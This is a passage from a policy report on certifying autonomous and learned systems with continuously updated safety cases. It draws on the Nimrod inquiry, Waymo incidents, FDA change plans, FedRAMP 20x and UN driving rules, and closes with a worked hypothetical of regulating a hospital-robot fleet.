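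Paperwork can also take the place of safety. Haddon-Cave (2017) describes consultants who wrote at length partly to justify their invoices, and auditors who checked whether the process was followed but not whether the argument was right. Offshore managers in HSE's survey also complained about bureaucracy, but one said that the rules had "forced us to go back to first principles". Much seems to depend on whether a platform's own engineers write its safety case, because they learn something by writing it, and a consultant takes that knowledge away when the contract ends.

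The maker also argues its own side, usually with data that nobody else has. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica at less than 6 miles an hour. Waymo said its model showed that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. That may be right, but nobody independent made the estimate, and a careful human might have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time. QinetiQ's official independence made no difference because it didn't read the reports, which weakens the usual defense that the maker knows the system best and an independent reviewer can correct any bias.

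### How safety cases for advanced AI depart from practice

Papers that propose safety cases for frontier AI often justify them by their use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this works only if developers also adopt those industries' methods. They contrast the usual focus on the finished model with aviation, where an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one step in the argument.

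Feakins and colleagues point out that one published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. They also note that another paper suggests turning successful safety arguments into fixed standards, although engineers use safety cases partly because fixed standards don't suit every system. They want developers to start safety work earlier, for example by changing the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or by considering whether people will be able to follow a new type of model's reasoning before they build it.

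The Nimrod aircraft's history supports writing safety cases during development. Its safety case was written more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service, when the project team could justify the design but do little to change it. Haddon-Cave (2017) warns against reconstructing a safety case that engineers should have written during development. A developer that begins its safety case when a model is ready for release is in a similar position and also faces pressure from the launch date.

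Engineers can calculate how a thicker engine fan blade will behave, but a developer that removes weapons research from a model's training data can't calculate what the model will still be able to work out. A safety case for an AI model therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model than a safety case for an engine does on tests of the finished engine.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks writing a safety case harms researchers' thinking, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that established safety cases do collect evidence about risks throughout development, so the objection applies mainly to the narrower version that AI developers use. This is a fair reply about the method as engineers intend it, but the Nimrod case shows that teams can fail to follow it.

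### Failures that updating can add

A safety case updated with operating data can become overconfident if it counts only accidents. If Nimrod couplings leaked about 28 times a year from 1988 to 2006, there were around 500 leaks without a catastrophic fire. A system that counted only fires would have become more confident with each leak. But 500 such leaks are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fire in one leak out of 170, or about one every six years. Haddon-Cave lists the habit of treating the leaks as normal among the causes of the accident. To avoid this error, the safety case has to count each leak as a safeguard failure, even if it causes no fire.

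Frequent revisions also add to the material that reviewers may leave unread. QinetiQ did not read reports that took years to produce, and a safety case that changes every month would need to be reviewed every month. The offshore regime originally required operators to resubmit their safety cases every three years, but later amendments relaxed this, according to Acheampong and colleagues. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 PIR Report* explains that the 2005 rules were meant to shift the regulator's effort from assessing documents to inspecting installations. An automated safety case could make reviewers even less attentive, because a dashboard that shows every claim in green looks as if someone has checked it. Software would have marked the Nimrod's leak rate as supported because the safety case cited in-service data.

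A maker may also restore a claim too soon after a fix. Five of the 19 school bus violations in Austin happened in November, after Waymo had said that software updates addressed the problem, and more followed the recall in December. At about one violation a week, two weeks without any would occur 14% of the time even if the update had changed nothing. Waymo would need three weeks without a violation, with buses running normally, to be 95% confident of any improvement, and the count would have to come from the buses' cameras.

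## What a regulator needs in order to accept the evidence

The Austin school district had cameras on its buses, so it could check whether Waymo's cars stopped for them. An authority that certifies a product seldom has such an independent source of evidence. Most of what it knows comes from the company that wants to sell the product, and if the safety case keeps changing, the company also controls when the authority receives new information. The authority can still base a certificate on such a case if it attaches conditions, but each condition has drawbacks.

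### What the certificate covers

The central legal question is what the authority certifies. The answer determines what evidence collected after approval can achieve:

| The certificate covers | What later evidence can do | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | End the certificate, or support an application for the next version | An FDA authorisation without a change plan | Every significant update starts again |
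| A range of versions | Show that a new version falls within the range | An FDA authorisation with a predetermined change control plan | It covers only changes that the maker foresaw |
| The maker's process | Show that the process still produces safe versions | Continuous authorisation of US military software | A good process can produce a bad version |

Suppose hospital robots running version 4 of their navigation policy hit people on polished floors. If each certificate covers one version, version 4 loses its certificate and the robots can return to version 3, which has its own. If the certificate covers the process for approving versions, the failure also casts doubt on version 3 and any later version, because the same people approve them all using the same tests.

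Evidence about a process also accumulates slowly. A maker that retrains every three months needs three years to complete 12 updates. Even if all 12 are harmless, the true rate of harmful updates could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, objects that rules about processes depend on the judgement of the people involved and set no minimum level of safety. This is a good argument against certifying a process alone. For learned systems, certifying a range of versions seems better, because the authority can test each version against stated limits and audit the process to judge how far to trust the maker's own tests.

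### Dynamic certification

The uses a certificate permits can also change. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose certifying a system for specific pairs of use and context, such as delivering parcels by drone in a suburb, and revising the list of permitted pairs as evidence comes in. They compare this to how the FDA approves medicines, first for narrow uses under careful oversight and later for wider ones.

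Testing has three stages, and a system can move back to an earlier one. In early-phase testing, engineers work with models and in the laboratory. In transitional testing, they put the system into controlled real-world settings and look for situations where it fails. In confirmatory testing, people use the system in the permitted contexts under close monitoring.

In one example, a drone that loses its radio connection must land where it is. The hazard is that it lands on a delivery robot in the street below. Using a simplified model of the streets, software calculates the drone's best route and the probability that it delivers its parcel without an incident. The designers first assume that the drone is as likely to lose its connection as to regain it, and the model gives a success probability of at least about 93%. If tests show that the two probabilities differ, the designers revise the model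 to treat them separately.

Regulators might permit drone flights only where the probability of losing the connection is at most 0.15. A suburb might meet this limit, but a city full of concrete buildings might meet it only if the drone had a better radio or there were more masts. If the drone can wait on rooftops until the street is clear, the limit becomes unnecessary, although some parcels will arrive very late.

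A 7% failure rate would be far too high for a real certificate, but the method replaces "safe in suburbs" with a number that an inspector can measure before the first flight. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a process that "terminates yet starts again", because the permitted contexts keep changing.

Narrowing the list of permitted contexts is much easier than widening it. An authority can remove a context on suspicion, but to add one it needs evidence that the permitted contexts may not provide. The hospital robots could work for years in wide corridors without anyone learning how they behave in narrow ones. Somebody has to let a few robots into the narrow corridors under supervision, so the authority always has to permit some limited use before the evidence fully supports it.

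In *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) apply dynamic certification to a delivery robot in a city and list what is still missing, including simulators with realistic pedestrians and standards precise enough to enforce. Their scheme also assumes that regulators or other independent experts can recognise good behaviour. They warn that dynamic certification could shrink to a checklist without these things, and that deploying a system and then watching it invites repeated failures.

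### Continuous authorisation in government cybersecurity

The closest working precedent is FedRAMP, the US government programme that vets the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. FedRAMP (2025) said it had been in crisis a year earlier. Authorisations took more than a year, sometimes almost two, and little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced 20x, a new path in which companies supply measurements instead of describing their security in long documents. Software checks these measurements, called Key Security Indicators, automatically and repeatedly. They resemble safety performance indicators. One might be the share of administrator accounts that require a second login step.

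Few full certifications have been issued so far. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reports seven in the new entry-level class by early November 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, had just earned the first in Class C, the class for common business services, and nearly 100 products were in the pipeline. Another 26 companies had received limited certifications during the pilots, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*, but the final rules require more assurance than the pilots did. FedRAMP plans to end the older kind of authorisation by the end of 2028, according to Mondaq's *Time For A Change*.

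The US military has a similar scheme, which certifies something closer to a process. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) lets a software team release new versions under a standing authorisation if the team already has an ordinary one, uses certified tools that block releases below set thresholds, controls its releases and monitors the running system. *Outpaced*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that reforms have left the first half of the military approval process almost untouched, and that this half takes the most time. A fast route for updates doesn't help a company that is still waiting for its first approval. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has since announced an overhaul of the whole process, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*.

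These schemes show that a government can accept measurements in place of documents and let changes through without approving each one. They don't yet show that the certified services suffer fewer break-ins, and the analogy with robots and cars is weak in other ways:

- Software can read a security setting at any moment, and the answer is right or wrong. Nobody can read an injury rate of one per 100,000 hours, which takes months of operation to estimate.
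- An agency that loses a cloud service can often wait or switch to another. A car that stops in a tunnel can cause an injury by stopping.
- FedRAMP controls access to a customer, the government, which can refuse to buy. Pedestrians never agreed to deal with a driverless car.

### A criterion fixed before the data arrive

If the maker can choose the test after seeing the results, it can usually find one it passes. A fleet of hospital robots whose injury rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of completing the required 300,000 hours, or 150 days, without an injury. If the maker runs the fleet for 300 days and then picks the best 150 consecutive days, the chance rises to 20%.

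The FDA's change control plans meet this condition because the agency authorises the pass marks as part of the plan. Clearly defined failure criteria can also speed up the review itself. FedRAMP (2026) lists them among the practices that significantly sped up reviews in its second 20x pilot.

The UN rules for automated driving leave the criterion open, which drew objections in the United States after NHTSA asked for comments on the draft in January 2026. Consumer Reports (2026) considers the comparison with a "competent and careful human driver" insufficient unless the regulator specifies how to measure it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation has the same complaint. It adds that requiring makers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, without specifying how many are enough, gives them an infinite number to test. The consumer group wants a number so that cars that fall short can be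 caught, while the industry wants one so that it knows when it has finished.

The problem is harder in American law, because federal safety standards have to be objective enough for manufacturers to certify their own cars. The Alliance cites NHTSA's admission, in a January 2025 proposal, that "the data, methods, and metrics to support such standards do not yet exist". It proposes putting the safety case in a separate regulation on documents and record-keeping, which would not have to test vehicle performance. That would probably overcome the legal obstacle, but the safety case would be only a file that NHTSA may inspect, so the updated evidence could support a recall but not certification.

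If a regulator fixes a criterion too early, the criterion may measure the wrong thing, and every maker will then work towards it. The regulator can reduce this risk by having each maker propose its own numerical criteria, accepting or refusing them before the trials begin, and publishing those it accepted.

### Access to the case, the logs and the exposure data

Exposure data measure how much a system was used, for example in hours or miles. Suppose one company reports 12 crashes and another 30. If the first company's cars drove 2 million miles and the second's drove 15 million, the first has three times the crash rate. NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report crashes, and Consumer Reports wants them to report the miles driven in automated mode as well, because crash counts alone can't show how safe the cars are. It also wants them to report whether the car had left its operational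 design domain, whether a system had failed and whether a remote worker was involved. FedRAMP has a similar gap, because agencies already use the services from the pilots widely but the programme lacks data on how much.

Makers worry about trade secrets. The Alliance points out that a safety case reveals design choices, test methods and the reasons behind engineering decisions. It asks for confidentiality agreements with everyone who reads one, redacted public versions, and disclosure limited to the minimum an assessment needs. The first two requests are reasonable. The third is risky if the maker decides what the minimum is, because an assessor often finds out what matters only by reading more than was necessary.

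The Alliance also wants assessors to ignore anything they learned from a competitor's safety case. That rule makes sense for a clever design but not for a hazard. If an assessor learns from one maker that a common laser scanner fails to detect dark clothing, the next maker that uses the scanner should have to answer a question about it. The authority can protect the first maker by asking every maker the question without saying where it came from.

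State and local authorities need data too. Consumer Reports wants federal rules to set a minimum for transparency and let states ask for more. The Austin school bus case supports this position.

### Records that nobody can change unnoticed

After an injury, a maker has a reason to alter its logs, and nobody can rerun the events to check them. A common safeguard is to calculate a daily digest of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each digest also covers the previous day's digest. If the maker sends the latest digest to the authority every evening, it can't later rewrite an old entry without producing a mismatch. The UN rules require comparable protection for the data recorder in automated vehicles, but the recorder holds only part of the evidence a safety case depends on.

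The authority also needs to record its own decisions. Since July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) has shown each product's certification history on its public page, so customers can see whether a product has had certification problems before.

Such logs can't prove that an entry is complete, because a robot that never detected a person had nothing to record. They also conflict with privacy, since the hospital robots' cameras film patients. The maker can delete a recording and keep its digest, which shows that the file existed and that someone removed it, but investigators can then no longer see what happened.

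### Assessors with the skill to object

The sharpest disagreement in the American comments is over who checks a safety case before the cars are on the road. Consumer Reports fears that safety cases will become "unreviewed self-attestations" without an independent assessment by NHTSA or outside experts. The Alliance regards any review before deployment as a form of type approval, for which NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the staff. It would let the agency inspect documents and conduct audits, with a focus on cars already in use. Despite these objections, the Alliance urged the United States to vote for the non-binding UN text.

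The Alliance also claims that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the UN text calls for. If so, that is a reason to train assessors. It also weakens the case for relying on later inspections, because an agency that can't judge a safety case before launch can't judge it afterwards either. The Alliance's detailed questions are harder to dismiss, because the draft doesn't specify whether an independent reviewer may work for the manufacturer, what qualifications reviewers need, or who is liable if a reviewer approves a case and somebody is then hurt.

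FedRAMP shows how outside review can fall short. Cloud companies hire and pay the private firms that assess their services. ProPublica found that FedRAMP authorised GCC High, a Microsoft product for sensitive government data, despite years of concerns about its security. It also reported cuts to FedRAMP's staff, though a government spokesperson told ProPublica that the programme now has stronger oversight. FedRAMP's new path doesn't remove the problem, because assessors in the second pilot were unsure how deep their tests should go. From January 2027, an independent assessment must cover every security indicator each year, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

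An authority could instead choose the assessor and charge the maker a fee. It could also plant errors in some safety cases to see whether assessors notice them, as the robots' maker might do with its release board.

The regulator also needs enough assessors to review the evidence. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the program received 26 complete submissions in its first 20x pilot and finished reviewing only 13, partly because of unexpected demand. Continuous updates add to the workload. If 200 makers each release four versions a year, and each version takes an assessor ten working days, the regulator needs about 36 full-time assessors, whom the makers can probably pay more than the regulator can.

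### A rule for changes and the power to stop

An authority can't review every change, so it needs a rule that separates changes it must approve from changes it only needs to be told about. Since February 2026, FedRAMP has let cloud companies announce significant changes instead of requesting permission. The Alliance wants a similar approach for cars, so that a small extension of the operational design domain does not require full recertification.

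A rule based on the size of a change is easy to evade, because a maker can split a big change into small ones. It's better to judge a change by its effect on the claims in the safety case, and to compare each version with a fixed baseline. The maker will usually decide whether a change is minor, so the authority has to check some of these decisions. If one in five of the changes a maker classes as minor is misclassified, an authority that examines ten of them at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake.

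The more an authority lets through without approval, the faster it must be able to act when something goes wrong. FedRAMP tested part of this ability in July 2026 by sending an emergency message to every certified service. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 had answered and ten had not, including the service of Knightscope, which makes security robots. FedRAMP publicly named the ten companies and gave them until 4 August to submit a plan or lose their certification the next day, 29 days after the first message. The test measured only whether companies answered their email, not the quality of their products. But an authority must be able to reach a company in order to tell it to stop a dangerous system.

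Four weeks is acceptable for an unanswered email but much too slow for a car that fails to recognise school buses. DOD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, the US military's newer scheme, lets a watch officer disconnect a system when monitoring reveals a high risk. For machines that operate among people, the authority needs milder measures that it can take at once, such as lowering a speed limit or closing one site. Otherwise it will hesitate to act, because a full suspension is expensive if the alarm is false. A hospital whose delivery robots were suspended at every false alarm would soon stop using them.

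### Protection for candid reporting

A good safety case lists reasons to doubt it. In the United States, people who sue a company can obtain its internal documents, so a lawyer might read that list aloud to a jury. The Alliance warns that safety cases, audit records, incident reports and recorder data would together create a legal burden that makers in most other countries don't face. It asks for rules that stop courts from treating internal safety analyses as admissions.

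Engineers who expect their doubts to be used in court will write fewer of them down, and the safety case will look tidier but be less useful to the authority. American aviation's confidential channel for hazard reports addresses a related problem. But broadly protecting engineers' written doubts from use in court would hurt injured people, who may have no other way to prove what the company knew. Cruise's problem after the 2023 crash in San Francisco was that it didn't pass on a video. Protection for engineers' doubts should not cover evidence like that.

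One workable rule would protect the company's analysis but not the facts. The company could write that its scanner might miss dark clothing without this counting as an admission, but a court could still see the logs, the injury records and the date on which the company learned of the first case. The protection should lapse if the company withheld the analysis from the authority. Plaintiffs would still lose some evidence, and legislators would have to decide whether better safety cases are worth that loss.

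### Approvals from other countries

In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected to the effects of mutual recognition. It warned that an EU committee could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on a single country's approval of Tesla's system.

Updated evidence makes it harder for countries to recognize each other's approvals. An approval of a headlamp means the same thing a year later, but an approval based on a changing safety case may cover different software by then, and the country that granted it may have restricted it. The other countries need to know about each restriction at once, and somebody has to decide whether it applies in those countries automatically.

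Evidence is also scattered when each authority sees only what happens on its own territory. If the 20 hospitals with the hypothetical robots were spread evenly over four countries and the rate of close passes doubled everywhere, a monitor for the whole fleet would catch the increase within a week 93% of the time. An authority that saw only its own five hospitals, and flagged eight or more close passes a week, would catch it only 40% of the time. So authorities that share approvals also have to share their reports, though the makers will resist this for the same reasons as before.

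The Alliance complains that the UN text does not settle whether one country would recognise another's audits of a safety management system. It hopes for some form of reciprocity between the members of the two UN agreements. But a country that relies on self-certification has no official assessment for others to recognise. The Alliance suggests that NHTSA could carry out a basic assessment through voluntary standards or its existing crash-test ratings.

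Countries could use the use-context pairs from dynamic certification to recognise each other's evidence without recognising the whole permission. An authority might accept its neighbour's finding that a car can handle motorways in the rain, and still ask for its own evidence about trams. The maker would still have to apply several times, which mutual recognition was supposed to prevent, but each later application would be much smaller than the first.

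### The conditions applied to the hospital robots

Suppose a public authority had to certify the 200 invented robots on the strength of a safety case that the maker keeps up to date. Its conditions might look like this:

| Condition | Invented requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Any version that the maker retrains on recordings from the same 20 hospitals and that passes the agreed tests |
| Access | The authority can read the safety case and the logs at any time, with operating hours for each version and hospital; hospitals send it their injury records directly |
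| Records | The maker sends a digest of the logs every evening |
| Assessor | The authority chooses one and charges the maker for about 40 working days a year |
| Changes | 14 days' notice of each retrained version; a new application for new sensors, heavier loads or new kinds of ward |
| Restriction | The authority can lower the speed limit immediately and stop the robots in one hospital within a day |
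| Candour | Courts can use the logs and injury records but can't treat the list of defeaters as an admission |

Under these conditions, the authority would have seen the four close passes on the polished floor in April as soon as the maker did. It could have removed polished floors from the permitted contexts until version 5 passed its tests there, and left the rest of the certificate unchanged.

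The authority's acceptance criterion needs a rule for injuries, because robots that meet the maker's design goal of one injury per million hours still have a 26% chance of injuring someone within 300,000 hours. The usual calculation for 95% confidence requires 474,000 hours if there was one injury and 630,000 if there were two. However, a maker who can move on to the next target after missing one gets several chances to pass, so a fleet exactly at the limit would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

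The authority could require 350,000 hours without an injury or 550,000 with only one, and reject the claim after a second injury. A fleet exactly at the limit would pass 4.5% of the time, and one that meets the design goal would pass 91%. The rule would also end a bad release early. If the robots were ten times as dangerous as the limit allows, the second injury would come after about ten days on average.

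The whole fleet needs 175 days to work 350,000 hours, and the maker wants to retrain every 90 days. The authority could accept some of the old version's hours, but it would have to defend the fraction it chose. It could also leave the decision to the maker. The maker could then keep one version for six months and earn a full certificate, or keep retraining every 90 days under a provisional certificate that limits the fleet to 200 robots and keeps them at low speed in crowded wards.
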